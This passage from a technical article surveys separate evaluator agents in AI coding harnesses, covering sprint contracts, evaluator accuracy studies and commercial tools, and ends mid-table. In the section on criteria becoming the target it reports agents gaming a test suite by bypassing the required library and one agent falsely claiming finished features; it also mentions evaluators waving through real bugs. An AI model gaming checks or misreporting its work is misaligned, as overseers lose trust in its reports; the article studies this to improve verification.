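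These findings are better evidence for a separate evaluator than the difference between the two finished programs. The generator had instructions to check its own work before handing over each sprint, so it had presumably missed these bugs. But Anthropic gives only a few examples, and not the total number of reports or how many were mistaken, so readers can't calculate how often the evaluator was right.

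### What one comparison can establish

Rajasekaran writes that he ran prompts through both set-ups, but he describes the comparison for only one prompt, with one run per set-up. He designed the harness and judged the results himself, knowing which set-up had produced each program. This is less of a problem when judging whether a game responds to key presses than when judging whether an interface feels polished.

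Chance is a bigger concern, because agents can produce very different programs from the same prompt. If both set-ups had a 50% chance of building a working play mode, a single run of each would show the harness succeeding and the single agent failing one time in four. The result is consistent with a large benefit from the harness, but it would not be very surprising if the harness had no benefit.

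Repeated runs could confirm the difference but not show what caused it, because the harness added a planner, contracts, an evaluator and far more computing time all at once. The planner may have helped by spelling out what play mode had to do. Written criteria may have improved the generator's work before the evaluator judged it, as they did in the front-end experiment. To isolate the evaluator's effect, Rajasekaran would have had to give a single agent the same specification and criteria, and six hours to test and repair its own work.

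The extra money could also have gone on more attempts. For $200, he could have run the single agent 22 times. Suppose that only one run in five produced a playable game. The chance of at least one success would then be

$$1 - 0.8^{22} \approx 0.99$$

Someone would still have to do the evaluator's job of finding the program that worked, but that is much less work than testing every sprint. Pressing an arrow key in each program would have ruled out failures like the one he saw. This strategy would work less well for errors that take longer to notice, such as the double charge.

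The evaluator's scores can't settle the matter either. They help track progress within one build, but Prabaker and Wilson report that they are not very comparable between runs or products. Rajasekaran did remove parts of the harness one at a time after moving to a newer model.

Prabaker calls the harness an expensive experiment and doesn't recommend it as the normal way to build an application. Wilson thinks the complete design is suitable mainly for new projects, because it would need a lot of adjustment and testing to fit an existing project's technologies and conventions. When asked about use inside Anthropic, Prabaker didn't name a production tool that the harness had built from start to finish. He said that teams had reused parts of it, for example by having one agent write a bug fix and another evaluate it.

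### Products with a separate evaluator

Commercial coding tools have also adopted parts of the pattern, usually in a form that is much cheaper to run. Claude Code users start its built-in evaluator by typing `/goal` followed by a condition for finishing. According to Anthropic's documentation, a small, fast model reads the condition and the conversation after each turn. It decides whether the condition has been met, has not yet been met, or cannot be met, and gives a short reason. If the condition has not yet been met, the coding agent continues, using that reason as guidance.

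This evaluator costs very little compared with the main agent, but it can't run commands or open files, so it has only what the coding agent has already shown in the conversation. It couldn't send the payment endpoint a second request while the first was still pending, which the evaluator in the March harness could have tried.

OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, documents a similar command in *Goal Completion Loop*. After each run, a second model checks a text version of the conversation for evidence that the job is done, such as file contents, command output and test results. OpenHands limits the number of rounds.

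Anthropic's Managed Agents, a service that runs agents on the company's own platform, has a feature called outcomes, in which the developer writes a rubric and a separate grader compares the finished work with it. Anthropic's *Outcomes* describes the grader as a second agent that only checks the work and can't see the working agent's reasoning. The grader scores each criterion separately and sends its explanation back to the working agent for another attempt. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* gives a default limit of three rounds and a maximum of 20. If the work still doesn't satisfy the rubric when the limit is reached, the session stops with a status showing why. The rubric isn't negotiated, because the developer supplies it before the work begins.

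Anthropic released outcomes to developers as a public beta in May 2026. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) claims that the feature raised task success by up to 10 percentage points over a standard prompting loop, with the biggest gains on the hardest problems. It gives gains of 8.4% for Word files and 10.1% for PowerPoint files. These are internal results, and Anthropic doesn't describe the tasks, give the number of runs or report a separate figure for code. It also doesn't say whether the agents in the standard loop had the rubric. If they didn't, some of the gain may have come from reading the criteria rather than from the grader.

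Missions, a system from the software company Factory, comes closest to the complete March design. Before any code exists, an orchestrator plans the project and writes a "validation contract", a list of how the finished software should behave. Other agents then build the features. At each milestone, independent validators test the accumulated work and, according to Factory, launch the application and navigate through it. The validators report problems but don't repair them, and the orchestrator turns their reports into new tasks.

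In *The Multi-Agent Architecture That Actually Ships*, Factory engineer Alvoeiro argues for writing the contract before the code, because tests written afterward can repeat the choices already made in the code. Factory's orchestrator writes this contract, whereas in Anthropic's harness the generator and evaluator negotiate one for each sprint. Factory may have developed its design independently.

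OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has a `/goal` command, but it doesn't separate the roles in the same way. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* tells users to state what should be true at the end, how to check it and what must stay unchanged. According to OpenAI's *Prompting* guide, Codex then uses the goal to judge whether its own task is complete.

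## What a sprint contract fixes before any code is written

If the planner writes only that "customers can safely retry a payment", the evaluator has to guess what to send, when to send it and which result counts as a failure. Anthropic added the sprint contract to turn statements like this into behaviour that an agent can test.

Before each sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator mainly checks that the generator is about to build the right thing, and the two agents revise the proposal until they agree.

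The criteria are fine-grained: the contract for Sprint 3 of the game maker had 27 for the level editor alone. *JoyFrontBench* (2026), a benchmark that judges web front ends against criteria fixed in advance, has about as many for a whole problem, with an average of 26 and a range of 11 to 52. A contract can also be too big. *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) describes a harness for mathematical proofs in which the generator must stop and request a smaller contract if it nears 75% of its context window.

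A sprint contract can reflect what earlier sprints produced, unlike the feature list of the November harness. The agents still agree on it before the code it covers is written, so the standard stays the same while the generator makes repairs. *A2Z GameSpec-Bench* (2026), which evaluates generated games against their design documents, found that a judge that picks its own requirements each time can give stable scores even though it is checking different things.

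### A contract for the payment endpoint

Anthropic's post quotes individual criteria but no complete contract, so the example here is invented. Suppose the generator first proposes the test it wrote earlier. The evaluator objects that apps retry because no reply has come, and this test always waits for one. It also asks what happens to a customer who buys two coffees. The generator adds criteria 3 and 4 and sends back a second draft:

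```
SPRINT CONTRACT, second draft (illustration)

Scope
  An endpoint that charges a card and stores the transaction.
  Retrying a payment never creates a second transaction.

Exclusions
  Refunds.
  Retries that reach different copies of the server.

Criteria
  1. A payment with a new key leads to one charge and one
     stored transaction.
  2. Repeating the request after the reply has arrived returns
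     the stored result and makes no new charge.
  3. If the card company takes 12 seconds to answer and the
     app repeats the request after 10, there is still one
     charge and one transaction.
  4. Two payments from the same card for the same amount,
     with different keys, lead to two charges and two
     transactions.
  5. Declined cards are handled properly.

Evidence
  The evaluator runs every test itself, against the running
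  server and a stand-in for the card company. It records the
  requests, the replies, the stand-in's list of charges and
  the transactions in the database.
```

Criterion 3 would expose the double charge, and criterion 4 would expose the misreading of "retry". Both are there only because the evaluator added them, and the format doesn't guarantee that it will add such criteria. Because refunds are listed as an exclusion, the evaluator won't fail the sprint for lacking them, and the developer can see that they haven't been tested.

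Criterion 5 is too vague, because almost any response to a declined card could count as proper. *JoyFrontBench* gives every criterion a precondition, an action, an expected observation and a list of admissible evidence. Repaired in that form, criterion 5 becomes:

| Part | Repaired criterion 5 |
| --- | --- |
| Precondition | The stand-in declines every charge |
| Action | Send one payment with a new key |
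| Expected observation | The app receives an error saying that the card was declined, and the database contains no paid transaction |
| Admissible evidence | The reply as received, and the database contents after the request |

The contract also has to include everything the evaluator will require. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026), agents wrote programs to answer questions from Eurostat data, and an output contract specified the format of the answers. The contract left out that the checker required the label "code" in front of each country in a ranking and units written out as "million euro". Many programs used "geo" and Eurostat's own unit codes, which the contract allowed, so the checker marked their correct figures as wrong. The researchers kept those results and reran the same tasks on the same model with a complete contract to measure how many apparent errors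 came from the omissions. A generator that negotiates its contract at least has a chance to ask about the format before writing code.

### The Verification Contract

Sion and April propose a stricter document called a Verification Contract. For each requirement, it lists guarantees (claims that a test could refute) and the evidence needed to accept them. In their example, a requirement that users can read only their own documents becomes four guarantees. One is that no request by one user returns another user's document, whether by direct access, a list, a search, paging or an export. The required evidence includes running the tests on copies of the program with deliberately damaged access checks. The tests must fail on every copy, so the contract sets a standard for the tests as well as the code.

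An agent may draft the contract, but only an agent on the checking side. A human then approves the contract, and it is fixed before any implementation exists. If the specification is ambiguous, the drafter records an open question for the human instead of choosing an answer. In the specimen, the open question is whether an administrator may read all documents. For the payment endpoint, the question might be what the app should receive if it retries while the first charge is still pending. In Anthropic's harness, the two agents negotiating a sprint contract have to settle such questions themselves because they have no human to ask.

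Sion and April argue that a human can keep up with this document because its length depends on the number of requirements and risks rather than the amount of code. But if all ten sprints of the game maker had contracts as long as the one for Sprint 3, the human would have to approve 270 criteria.

The study shows how often a checker notices ambiguity. Verifiers that started from the specification, before seeing any code, raised at least one open question in 91.1% of task runs, counting every question whether or not it was useful. The study didn't test the contract itself, because the verifiers received the specification directly and nobody drafted or approved a contract.

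A better test came from the documents and payments service, whose specification deliberately left five points open. Sion and April report that verifiers raised two of them: how to ignore the difference between upper and lower case in letters outside the basic English alphabet, and whether an empty payment key is valid. In ten runs where a verifier using the generator's model started with only the specification, the first question came up in seven and the second in eight. The generator's own validation never raised either question, and neither did verifiers that had the code from the start. Existing code already contains an answer to each question, which may be why those verifiers didn't raise them.

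The verifier from another provider also didn't list them, even though it started from the specification. No verifier listed the question about the administrator, which Sion and April had used as their example. Starting from the specification seems to reveal some ambiguities, but a human can't assume that the list of open questions is complete.

### How this differs from design by contract

Programmers already know the word "contract" from design by contract, which Bertrand Meyer developed in the 1980s for the programming language Eiffel. The contract is between two pieces of code, and programmers write its terms into the code as conditions. A precondition states what must be true when one piece of code calls the other, a postcondition states what the called code guarantees when it finishes, and an invariant states what must stay true between calls. If a programmer turns the checks on, the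 program reports an error whenever a condition fails.

The payment handler could have a postcondition that the database contains exactly one transaction with the request's key. On the busy evening, this check would fail when the handler saved the second transaction. The developer would learn of the bug immediately, but the customer would already have paid twice. Under the sprint contract, the evaluator has to produce the slow reply before it accepts the work. But a postcondition can keep checking every payment after release, when the evaluator no longer runs, so a sprint contract could require the postcondition as one of its criteria.

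### Easy criteria and shared misreadings

The generator writes the first draft of the criteria for its own work, so it can propose easy ones. It can do this unintentionally, for example by proposing a test that always waits for a reply. In Anthropic's harness, the evaluator's review is supposed to prevent this, but Anthropic doesn't report how many proposals the evaluator sent back or what changed as a result.

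*Multi-Paradigm Agent Interaction in Practice* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a mechanism also called a sprint contract. One model, the generator, drafts deliverables, success criteria and a plan, and another scores the draft from 0 to 1. The draft needs at least 0.8 for approval. If it still falls short after three rounds, the system adopts the generator's latest version anyway.

They tried this on five tasks. Three drafts passed in the first round, although the paper's text gives the share as 80%. In the blog post draft, the reviewer noticed that a step for making charts was missing, and the revised version passed. The dashboard draft still scored only 0.78 after three rounds, and the system went ahead with it. So a reviewer can find an omission, but under this rule a draft goes ahead even after failing review three times. Sion and April's remedy, still untested, is to keep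 the generator out of the drafting altogether. There was no comparison without the review, and the scores are a model's opinion of the plans, so they don't show whether the finished work improved.

Agreement between the agents doesn't help if both misread the specification. If both mistake a second coffee within a minute for a retry, they will write that into the contract, the generator will build it and the evaluator will approve it. *Construction Contracts for Generated Embedded Domain-Specific Language Programs* (2026) addresses a similar problem in measuring generated programs. In that paper, a contract is a plan of a program's structure, made before a model generates the program. Comparing the program only with its contract would reward a model for following a wrong plan, so the main measure compares the program with a reference program.

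The payment endpoint has no reference program, so the remedy is for a human to read the criteria. A contract helps because a rule about merging payments within a minute is much easier to spot as one line there than inside a handler. But Sion and April did not test human approval. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026), a study of developers who write specifications for their agents, also leaves to future work whether human involvement in acceptance criteria improves verification.

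### Behaviour that nobody listed

As with a specification, the evaluator won't check anything the contract omits. One remedy is a template that prompts the drafter to consider more kinds of behaviour. Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, tested this on 72 people who had taken courses in requirements engineering. Each used ChatGPT-4o to write a Python function that either suggested meeting times or checked whether resources could cover a set of requests. One group started prompting straight away. A second first filled in a light template, with fields for inputs, outputs, constraints and acceptance criteria. The third used a longer template that also covered properties that must always hold, forbidden behaviour, edge cases and rules for breaking ties.

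| Preparation | Hidden tests failed, out of 33 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21.5 | |
| Light template with acceptance criteria | 19.7 | 8.7% fewer |
| Longer template | 11.4 | 47.2% fewer |

The longer template helped most with properties that must always hold. Programs failed 93% of the tests for these properties without preparation and 31% with the longer template. The groups differed clearly in a simple comparison, but in a model that adjusted for other factors, the longer template's advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Only one of the 24 people who used the longer template passed every test.

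Specifications with acceptance criteria were associated with more failures. Onagh and Nayebi suspect that people wrote such criteria for harder specifications. A simpler explanation is that the longer template, as printed, had no field for them, so this result may mostly reflect the difference between the two templates. Either way, acceptance criteria alone did little. This suggests adding headings such as "must always hold" and "must never happen" to a sprint contract. Onagh and Nayebi did not test such headings on contracts written by agents, however, and the model they used, ChatGPT-4o, is old.

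The agents can also add criteria later, when somebody notices a gap, but developers don't seem to do this often. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) examined specifications in student projects built with coding agents. It found that 86% of the specifications listed acceptance criteria and 85% stated what was out of scope, but only 12% changed after implementation began.

Requirements from earlier sprints, like the earlier request in the cleo project, are also easy to omit. *SpecPath* (2026) suggests keeping a ledger that gives each requirement an identity, a scope and a status, such as active, superseded or cancelled. The agent would plan from all the active entries, including old ones. This suggestion has no experiment to support it.

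### When the criteria become the target

A generator that knows the criteria can satisfy them and neglect the rest of the job, even without the cheating that *ImpossibleBench* measured. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents to rebuild a data table as a reusable library in Angular, a framework for web interfaces. A suite of 222 tests clicked through a demo page that was supposed to use the library. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agents could run the suite as they worked and see the names of the failing tests, but not the tests' code.

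In 11 of those 12 runs, the agents used the suite and passed 221 or 222 tests each time. But in seven of the 11, the demo page had its own code for at least one main function, such as sorting or selecting rows, and the library's version was missing or unused. One run produced no library, yet the agent's closing message listed sorting and selection among the finished parts. The agents without the suite built real libraries, but these failed 33 to 74 of the tests.

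Ma and colleagues added a warning to some prompts that described the suite as "a development aid, not as the goal". The three Claude Opus 4.7 runs with this warning produced libraries that the demo page used. GPT-5.5 did not use the library in either of its runs with the suite. With so few runs, the warning seems to help one agent at best.

Sion and April's remedy is to withhold the evaluator's tests and return only examples of failures. Their generator never produced a faulty program, so the study couldn't show whether this keeps an agent focused on the whole job. Another option is to make the neglected requirement a criterion in the contract. To confirm their results, Ma and colleagues disabled functions in the library and checked whether the demo page stopped working. A sprint contract for the data table could include that check, though Ma and colleagues didn't give it to their agents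 in advance.

### Experiments with and without a contract

No published experiment seems to compare the same harness with and without a negotiated sprint contract. Rajasekaran dropped the sprints after moving to Opus 4.6, but because the model and the evaluation schedule also changed, the effect of the contract can't be isolated.

*Software Delegation Contracts* (Schmalbach, 2026) describes the closest experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did ten small tasks in a program of about 600 lines. They received each task either as a well-written request or as a contract with the same information under headings for exclusions, permitted files, expected tests, required evidence and acceptance criteria. Nobody negotiated these contracts. All 64 runs passed the hidden checks, so the contracts had no errors to prevent.

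Agents stated known limitations in 80% of their reports when they had a contract and in none when they had a plain request. Reviewers who didn't know which version the agent had received rated the evidence 4.7 out of 5 with a contract and 3.9 without one. The reviewers were Claude models, like the agents, so their ratings may not match what people would find useful. Contracts increased token use by 13% and running time by 38%, which may be worthwhile on riskier work.

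Contracts have had larger effects where several agents build parts of the same program. In *Contract-Coding* (Lin, Zhao and Shi, 2026), one agent drafts a contract and another audits it before any coding starts. With GPT-4o, removing the contract reduced the success rate on one game from 100% to 65%. This contract mainly fixes the files and the interfaces between them, so that parts written in parallel fit together. In *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026), agents that received the exact scope and contract in advance integrated a breaking change in all 15 runs on a frontier model, while agents that received a vague, late warning or no warning never did. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of early notice from that of precise instructions. Both results concern coordination between generators, which is a different problem from deciding when one generator's work is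 done.

Planning can also make the work worse. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) had agents write code for evaluating other agents. Writing the code directly did at least as well as planning first in 74% of comparisons. The planned versions had 6.6 times as much code, much of it in files that nothing used. Planning helped once the agents also had instructions on how to design an evaluation. A contract that lets the generator add features could lead to the same kind of excess code, which is another reason to write down exclusions.

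*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* reports interviews with 21 practitioners. They said agents worked more reliably when given written specifications, but they couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the specifications and how much from better models. Their agents still departed from the specifications, and some teams had built their own checks to detect this.

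## What the evaluator checks and how often it is right

To catch errors, an evaluator must compare the finished code with the contract. Criterion 3 of the payment contract requires a single charge when the card company answers late. To check it, the evaluator could read the handler, run the project's existing tests, write a new test, or start the server and send two overlapping requests. Each method reveals only some errors.

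### Four ways to check the same code

| What the evaluator does | What it can find in the payment endpoint | What it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads the code | The handler saves the key only after charging, which leaves a gap for a second request | Errors that show only when the code runs or that depend on code outside the change |
| Runs existing tests | Older features that the new code has broken | The double charge, because no existing test sends overlapping requests |
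| Writes new tests from the specification | Two charges, if it thinks of a slow reply | Cases it doesn't think of |
| Operates the running application | Two transactions, if it pays again while the first request is pending | Features it never opens, and effects it can't perceive |

Reading code takes little compute and can reveal a fault that no test triggers. In *CR-Bench* (2026), four agents reviewed changes known to contain a defect. They were good at finding faulty logic and errors at the boundaries between parts of a program. They found none of the memory faults, which usually become visible only when a program runs, and they often missed defects that depended on the environment or on other software. The result for memory faults may rest on very few cases, since faulty logic dominates the benchmark's later version.

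Existing tests mainly protect old behaviour. In a side experiment, Cuadron and Gupta gave the models access to the developers' tests for earlier requests, which they otherwise hid. With these tests, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 succeeded on the next request 4 to 5 percentage points more often. Some of that gain may have come from names and conventions that the tests revealed.

An evaluator that runs tests can still misread the results. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discarded 35 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark, because Terminal-Bench's software counted skipped tests as passes. An evaluator with the same flaw would approve the payment endpoint even if the slow-reply test had been skipped.

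A new test can cover previously untested behaviour, and the evaluator can rerun it after every repair. But the evaluator must decide what the correct result is, so it can write a test that checks for the wrong one.

Operating the application shows whether its parts work together. Anthropic's evaluator later tested a music program and found that the record button switched on and off without capturing sound, and that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. The generator had already tested its own work before handing it over. Claude can't hear, so the evaluator was little help in judging the music.

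### Measuring both kinds of mistake

An evaluator that rejects everything never approves faulty code, so the number of errors it catches means little on its own. Researchers therefore measure false acceptances as a share of all wrong code and false rejections as a share of all correct code. Youden's J combines the two rates:

$$J = \Pr[\text{reject} \mid \text{wrong}] + \Pr[\text{accept} \mid \text{correct}] - 1$$

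J is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one that always accepts, always rejects or decides at random. If every review ends in a decision, J is also the rejection rate for wrong code minus the rejection rate for correct code. An evaluator that rejects 60% of wrong code and 58% of correct code has a J of only 0.02, because its verdict hardly depends on whether the code is correct.

### Ten models review finished code

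Cuadron and Gupta measured these rates for their ten coding agents. They took 109 wrong implementations from each agent's unattended runs and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request from another attempt by the same agent. Every agent then reviewed all 2,180 implementations, for a total of 21,800 reviews.

A reviewer started in a fresh environment and was not told who had written the code. It could write and run tests, with a limit of 60 model calls and 45 minutes of running tools. It then had to accept the implementation, reject it or abstain.

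| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | J | Both halves of a pair judged correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.08 | 9.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 0.05 | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 | 12.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 0.04 | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 0.03 | 4.8% |
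| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 | 8.6% |
| GPT-6.1 | 41.6% | 57.1% | 0.01 | 8.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 0.01 | 3.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | -0.02 | 3.7% |

Reviews without a decision count as neither acceptances nor rejections, so J is lower for the two GLM models than one would expect from their other figures.

Seven reviewers accepted most of the wrong code. The three GPT models were much stricter, but they rejected correct code almost as often as wrong code. Opus 5.5 did best, but it still accepted more than three quarters of the wrong implementations.

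The pairs help explain why the strict reviewers did so badly. GPT-6 Astra rejected the wrong version and accepted the correct one in 8.6% of pairs, and its overall rates imply that it did the reverse in about 7%. In nearly all the others it gave both versions the same verdict, so its decision seems to have depended far more on the request than on the code.

Writing tests didn't solve the problem. In 94 to 98% of reviews, the reviewer had tests that ran and exercised the code. Counting only those reviews changes each rate by at most two percentage points. The wrong version failed the tests and the correct version passed them in only 2 to 13% of the usable cases.

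These implementations were unusually hard to judge because their author had submitted each one as complete, nearly always after running tests, so most obvious mistakes were probably gone. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many errors a reviewer would catch in untested code. But in Anthropic's harness, the generator also checks its work before the evaluator sees it, so the evaluator likewise has to find the errors that remain after those checks.

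Some of the verdicts may also be less mistaken than they look. The hidden tests, rather than the code, were probably at fault in about 17% of the failures in the main experiment. If the same share applies here, even an ideal reviewer would accept about 17% of the code marked wrong. Other implementations were marked wrong because they broke an earlier request, which a reviewer can hardly notice without knowing that request.

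Code that passes every hidden test may still have a fault, so some of Astra's rejections of "correct" code could be justified. This is less likely because the specifications describe only what the hidden tests require. The models also tended to judge their own code more leniently, which the averages don't show. This tendency was strongest in the three GPT models.

### What happens to a thousand submissions

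Half of the code in this experiment was wrong. In ordinary work most submissions are correct, so a rejection is more likely to be a mistake. Suppose a generator submits 1,000 pieces of work, of which 50 are wrong and 950 are correct. This 5% error rate is within the 3 to 6% failure rate per request that Cuadron and Gupta observed in their chains.

| | With Opus 5.5's rates | With GPT-6 Astra's rates |
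| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty submissions caught, out of 50 | About 11 | About 30 |
| Correct submissions rejected, out of 950 | About 74 | About 555 |
| Share of rejections that are justified | 13% | 5% |
| Share of accepted work that is faulty | 4.2% | 4.9% |

Without a reviewer, 5% of the accepted work would be faulty. A reviewer with Opus 5.5's rates would reduce this to 4.2%, but it would raise more than six false alarms for every fault it caught. A reviewer with Astra's rates would catch far more faults by rejecting more than half of all work, and the work it accepted would be hardly more reliable than the work it rejected.

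At a 5% fault rate, there are 19 correct submissions for every faulty one. For half of its rejections to be justified, an evaluator must be 19 times as likely to reject wrong code as correct code. Opus 5.5 was about three times as likely. Even an evaluator that caught every fault would have to reject less than about 5.3% of correct submissions.

The calculation may overstate the false alarms. Every correct implementation in the experiment was for a request that the same agent had failed in another attempt, so these requests were harder than average. A reviewer might reject correct code less often when the request is easy.

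### AI reviewers on pull requests

Other studies have found much better detection. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark built from pull requests, which are proposed changes that other people or programs review before a project adopts them. Each pull request had introduced a bug that a person later confirmed. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two large proprietary projects at one company.

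The reviewing agent received the project as it stood at the time, with the later history removed, and wasn't told that the change contained a bug. It listed its findings in order of severity. Three models then decided by majority vote whether any of the top five matched the known bug.

On the open-source tasks, Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs, while Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7%. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had spotted before the change was adopted, and 64.2% of those that reviewers had missed and people discovered only afterwards.

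These figures are compatible with the much lower ones from Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, because Yang and colleagues' agent could list five suspected bugs without deciding whether to reject the change. Every pull request contained a bug, so the study measured how many bugs the agents found but not how often they would flag correct code. The open-source bugs and their fixes were also public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. On the proprietary code, performance fell by up to 25.5%, partly because more of those bugs required knowledge of the wider project.

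The agents spent most of their effort reading. Opus 5 ran code in 9.7% of its turns and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9%. Yang and colleagues found that agents sometimes believed a misleading description or code comment, or misjudged how an outside library behaved. Running the code could have exposed some of these errors.

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) got lower results with older models in *CR-Bench-v2*. They traced 174 known defects in Python projects back to the pull requests that introduced them. Their own reviewing agents either made a single pass over the change or criticised and revised their first review. The best, running on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the defects. With revision, the same two models found nearly half of the high-severity defects and about a quarter of the medium-severity ones.

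Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, found only 8.1% of the known defects, although model judges rated 78.0% of its comments as useful. A comment could count as useful if it suggested a better style or a faster method, or identified some other real defect. A team that chooses a reviewer by how helpful its comments seem could end up with one that misses most serious bugs. The usefulness rating is also uncertain because, in a sample of 60 comments, one of the model judges agreed with the majority of three developers 72% of the time, and the developers often disagreed with each other.

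These studies involve different commercial interests. Most of Yang's team works at Microsoft, which sells Copilot, and their best result came from an agent running in Copilot's command-line tool. Pereira and colleagues tested Google's product but work at the software company Nutanix, not at Google. Both groups replayed old pull requests, so neither measured what happens when developers use a reviewer every day.

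Records from daily use show that AI review is common. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) covers more than 187,000 agent-written pull requests that Copilot reviewed and about 43,000 that OpenAI's Codex reviewed. Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments per pull request from its own product and 1.49 per pull request from others. Codex left about 0.9, whether the pull request came from its own product or another. These counts don't distinguish correct warnings from false alarms.

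Yang and colleagues cite two studies of how automated code review affects developers. In an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests, developers acted on many of the automated comments, but they also reported faulty and irrelevant ones, and requests took longer to close on average. In a controlled study, expert developers who received model-written reviews found more low-severity problems but not more high-severity ones, and they didn't save time or feel more confident in their reviews.

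### Writing tests that tell right from wrong

When an evaluator writes tests, each test must accept every correct program and reject faulty ones. In the finite element study by Hamdi and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 was better than GPT-6 Astra at writing programs but much worse at writing such tests. GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third of 15 models at writing them, with a success rate of 74.3%, although only 54.1% of its programs were correct.

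Hamdi and colleagues gave the model a name and description for each test, which made the task easier than it would be in practice. An evaluator checking the payment endpoint has to identify the slow reply as a case to test before it can write the test.

In a smaller experiment, Cuadron and Gupta left that choice to four models, which wrote whole sets of tests from the specification alone. Depending on the model, only 30 to 56% of these sets accepted the developers' correct code. They rejected 13 to 84% of the wrong implementations, but each of those rates comes from only 7 to 20 projects.

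GLM-5.2's test sets failed 84% of the wrong code, but only 42% of the sets passed the correct code, so many of those failures probably had nothing to do with the actual fault. A generator trying to pass such tests could spend hours changing code that already worked.

*VerifierBench* offers a likely explanation for these false oracles. Yin and colleagues asked 19 models to write programs that check whether a task was done correctly. The 222 tasks included bug fixes in real software, customer-service jobs and requests to call particular functions. They tested these programs on 4,993 hidden examples of correct and incorrect work. The correct examples included alternative solutions, while the incorrect ones included unfinished work, near misses and deliberate attempts to fool the checker.

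The checkers rejected 79 to 96% of the wrong examples, depending on the model, but accepted only 21 to 70% of the correct ones. GPT-6 Astra scored highest when all models used the same harness. Its checkers rejected 94.6% of the wrong examples and accepted 67.4% of the correct ones, which gives a J of 0.62. On the bug fixes, the checkers accepted only 40% of correct solutions on average.

In the records of nine models, 88 to 96% of false rejections came from checkers that rejected every example for their task. One customer-service task involved three office items, but the checker's keyword list for office items left out one of them, headphones, so it counted two and rejected all nine correct solutions. For a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, two checkers prohibited changes to a folder that the task allowed the agent to edit, and each rejected all four correct fixes.

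The models had tried out their checkers before submitting them. Yin and colleagues examined 16 checkers with unjustified conditions like these. Eight had passed their trials because the model that wrote the checker had tried only solutions that the condition allowed. For the other eight, the model had never seen a correct solution pass, and said so in its final message. The researchers selected these cases to explain known failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each problem is.

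The same mistake could easily happen with the payment endpoint. Suppose the evaluator looks for stored payments in a database table called "transactions", but the generator has named the table "payments". The evaluator finds no payment and rejects a handler that works. To prevent this, Yin and colleagues suggest testing the checker on several correct solutions that differ in ways the task permits, though they did not try this themselves. Asking Astra to reason harder made almost no difference to its overall score.

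A J of 0.62 is much higher than the 0.15 in the review experiment, but the two studies used very different wrong examples. Yin and colleagues constructed most of theirs, and a checker can reject unfinished work without understanding the task well. Cuadron and Gupta used mistakes that coding agents had missed in their own work.

In one experiment, most reviewers were too lenient, while in the other, the checking programs were too strict. This may be because a program applies its conditions mechanically, whereas a reviewer can notice a discrepancy and then wrongly conclude that it doesn't matter.

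### Making an evaluator stricter

Anthropic observed this kind of leniency in the evaluator for its March 2026 harness. In early runs, the evaluator would identify a real problem, dismiss it as minor, and approve the work. It also tested superficially and rarely tried unusual cases, so subtle bugs got through.

Rajasekaran corrected this by hand. In each round of tuning, he read the evaluator's logs, looked for decisions he disagreed with, and rewrote its prompt to address them. He had used scored examples for the front-end evaluator. He found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work.

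Yang and colleagues found that prompting the reviewer to explore the project more thoroughly improved bug detection by up to 5.8%, at 1.1 times the cost. Using several agents improved it by 4.7%, at 5.55 times the cost. Such prompts address shallow testing, but they don't necessarily stop an evaluator from excusing the bugs it finds.

Even after tuning, Anthropic's evaluator missed layout faults and deeper bugs that Rajasekaran noticed in the game maker. He may not have noticed every fault it missed, and he doesn't report how many it caught or missed before and after each change to the prompt.

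He also doesn't report how often the stricter evaluator rejected correct work. This matters because an evaluator can become stricter without getting better at recognising faults, as GPT-6 Astra's results show. A developer could check for this by keeping a set of finished features, some correct and some with known faults, and running the evaluator on all of them after each change to its prompt. If the rejection rates for faulty and correct features rise by the same amount, J hasn't improved.

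## How independent the evaluator has to be

A strict evaluator can still approve the double charge if it overlooks slow replies, as the generator did. How likely that is depends on how much the two agents have in common. A developer can give the evaluator a fresh conversation, hide the source code from it, run it on a different model, or let it decide when the work is finished. The experiments so far support some of these measures much better than others.

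### What a developer can separate

Sion and April adapt the three kinds of independence in IEEE 1012 to agents. Technical independence covers both the evaluator's context and its model. Managerial independence means the generator's control loop doesn't start, configure or stop the evaluator. Financial independence becomes incentive independence, so the evaluator's objective must not depend on the generator's success. Access to the source code needs to be specified separately, because an evaluator can start from a fresh conversation and still read the generator's program.

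| Dimension | The evaluator is independent if | What can happen to the payment endpoint otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- |
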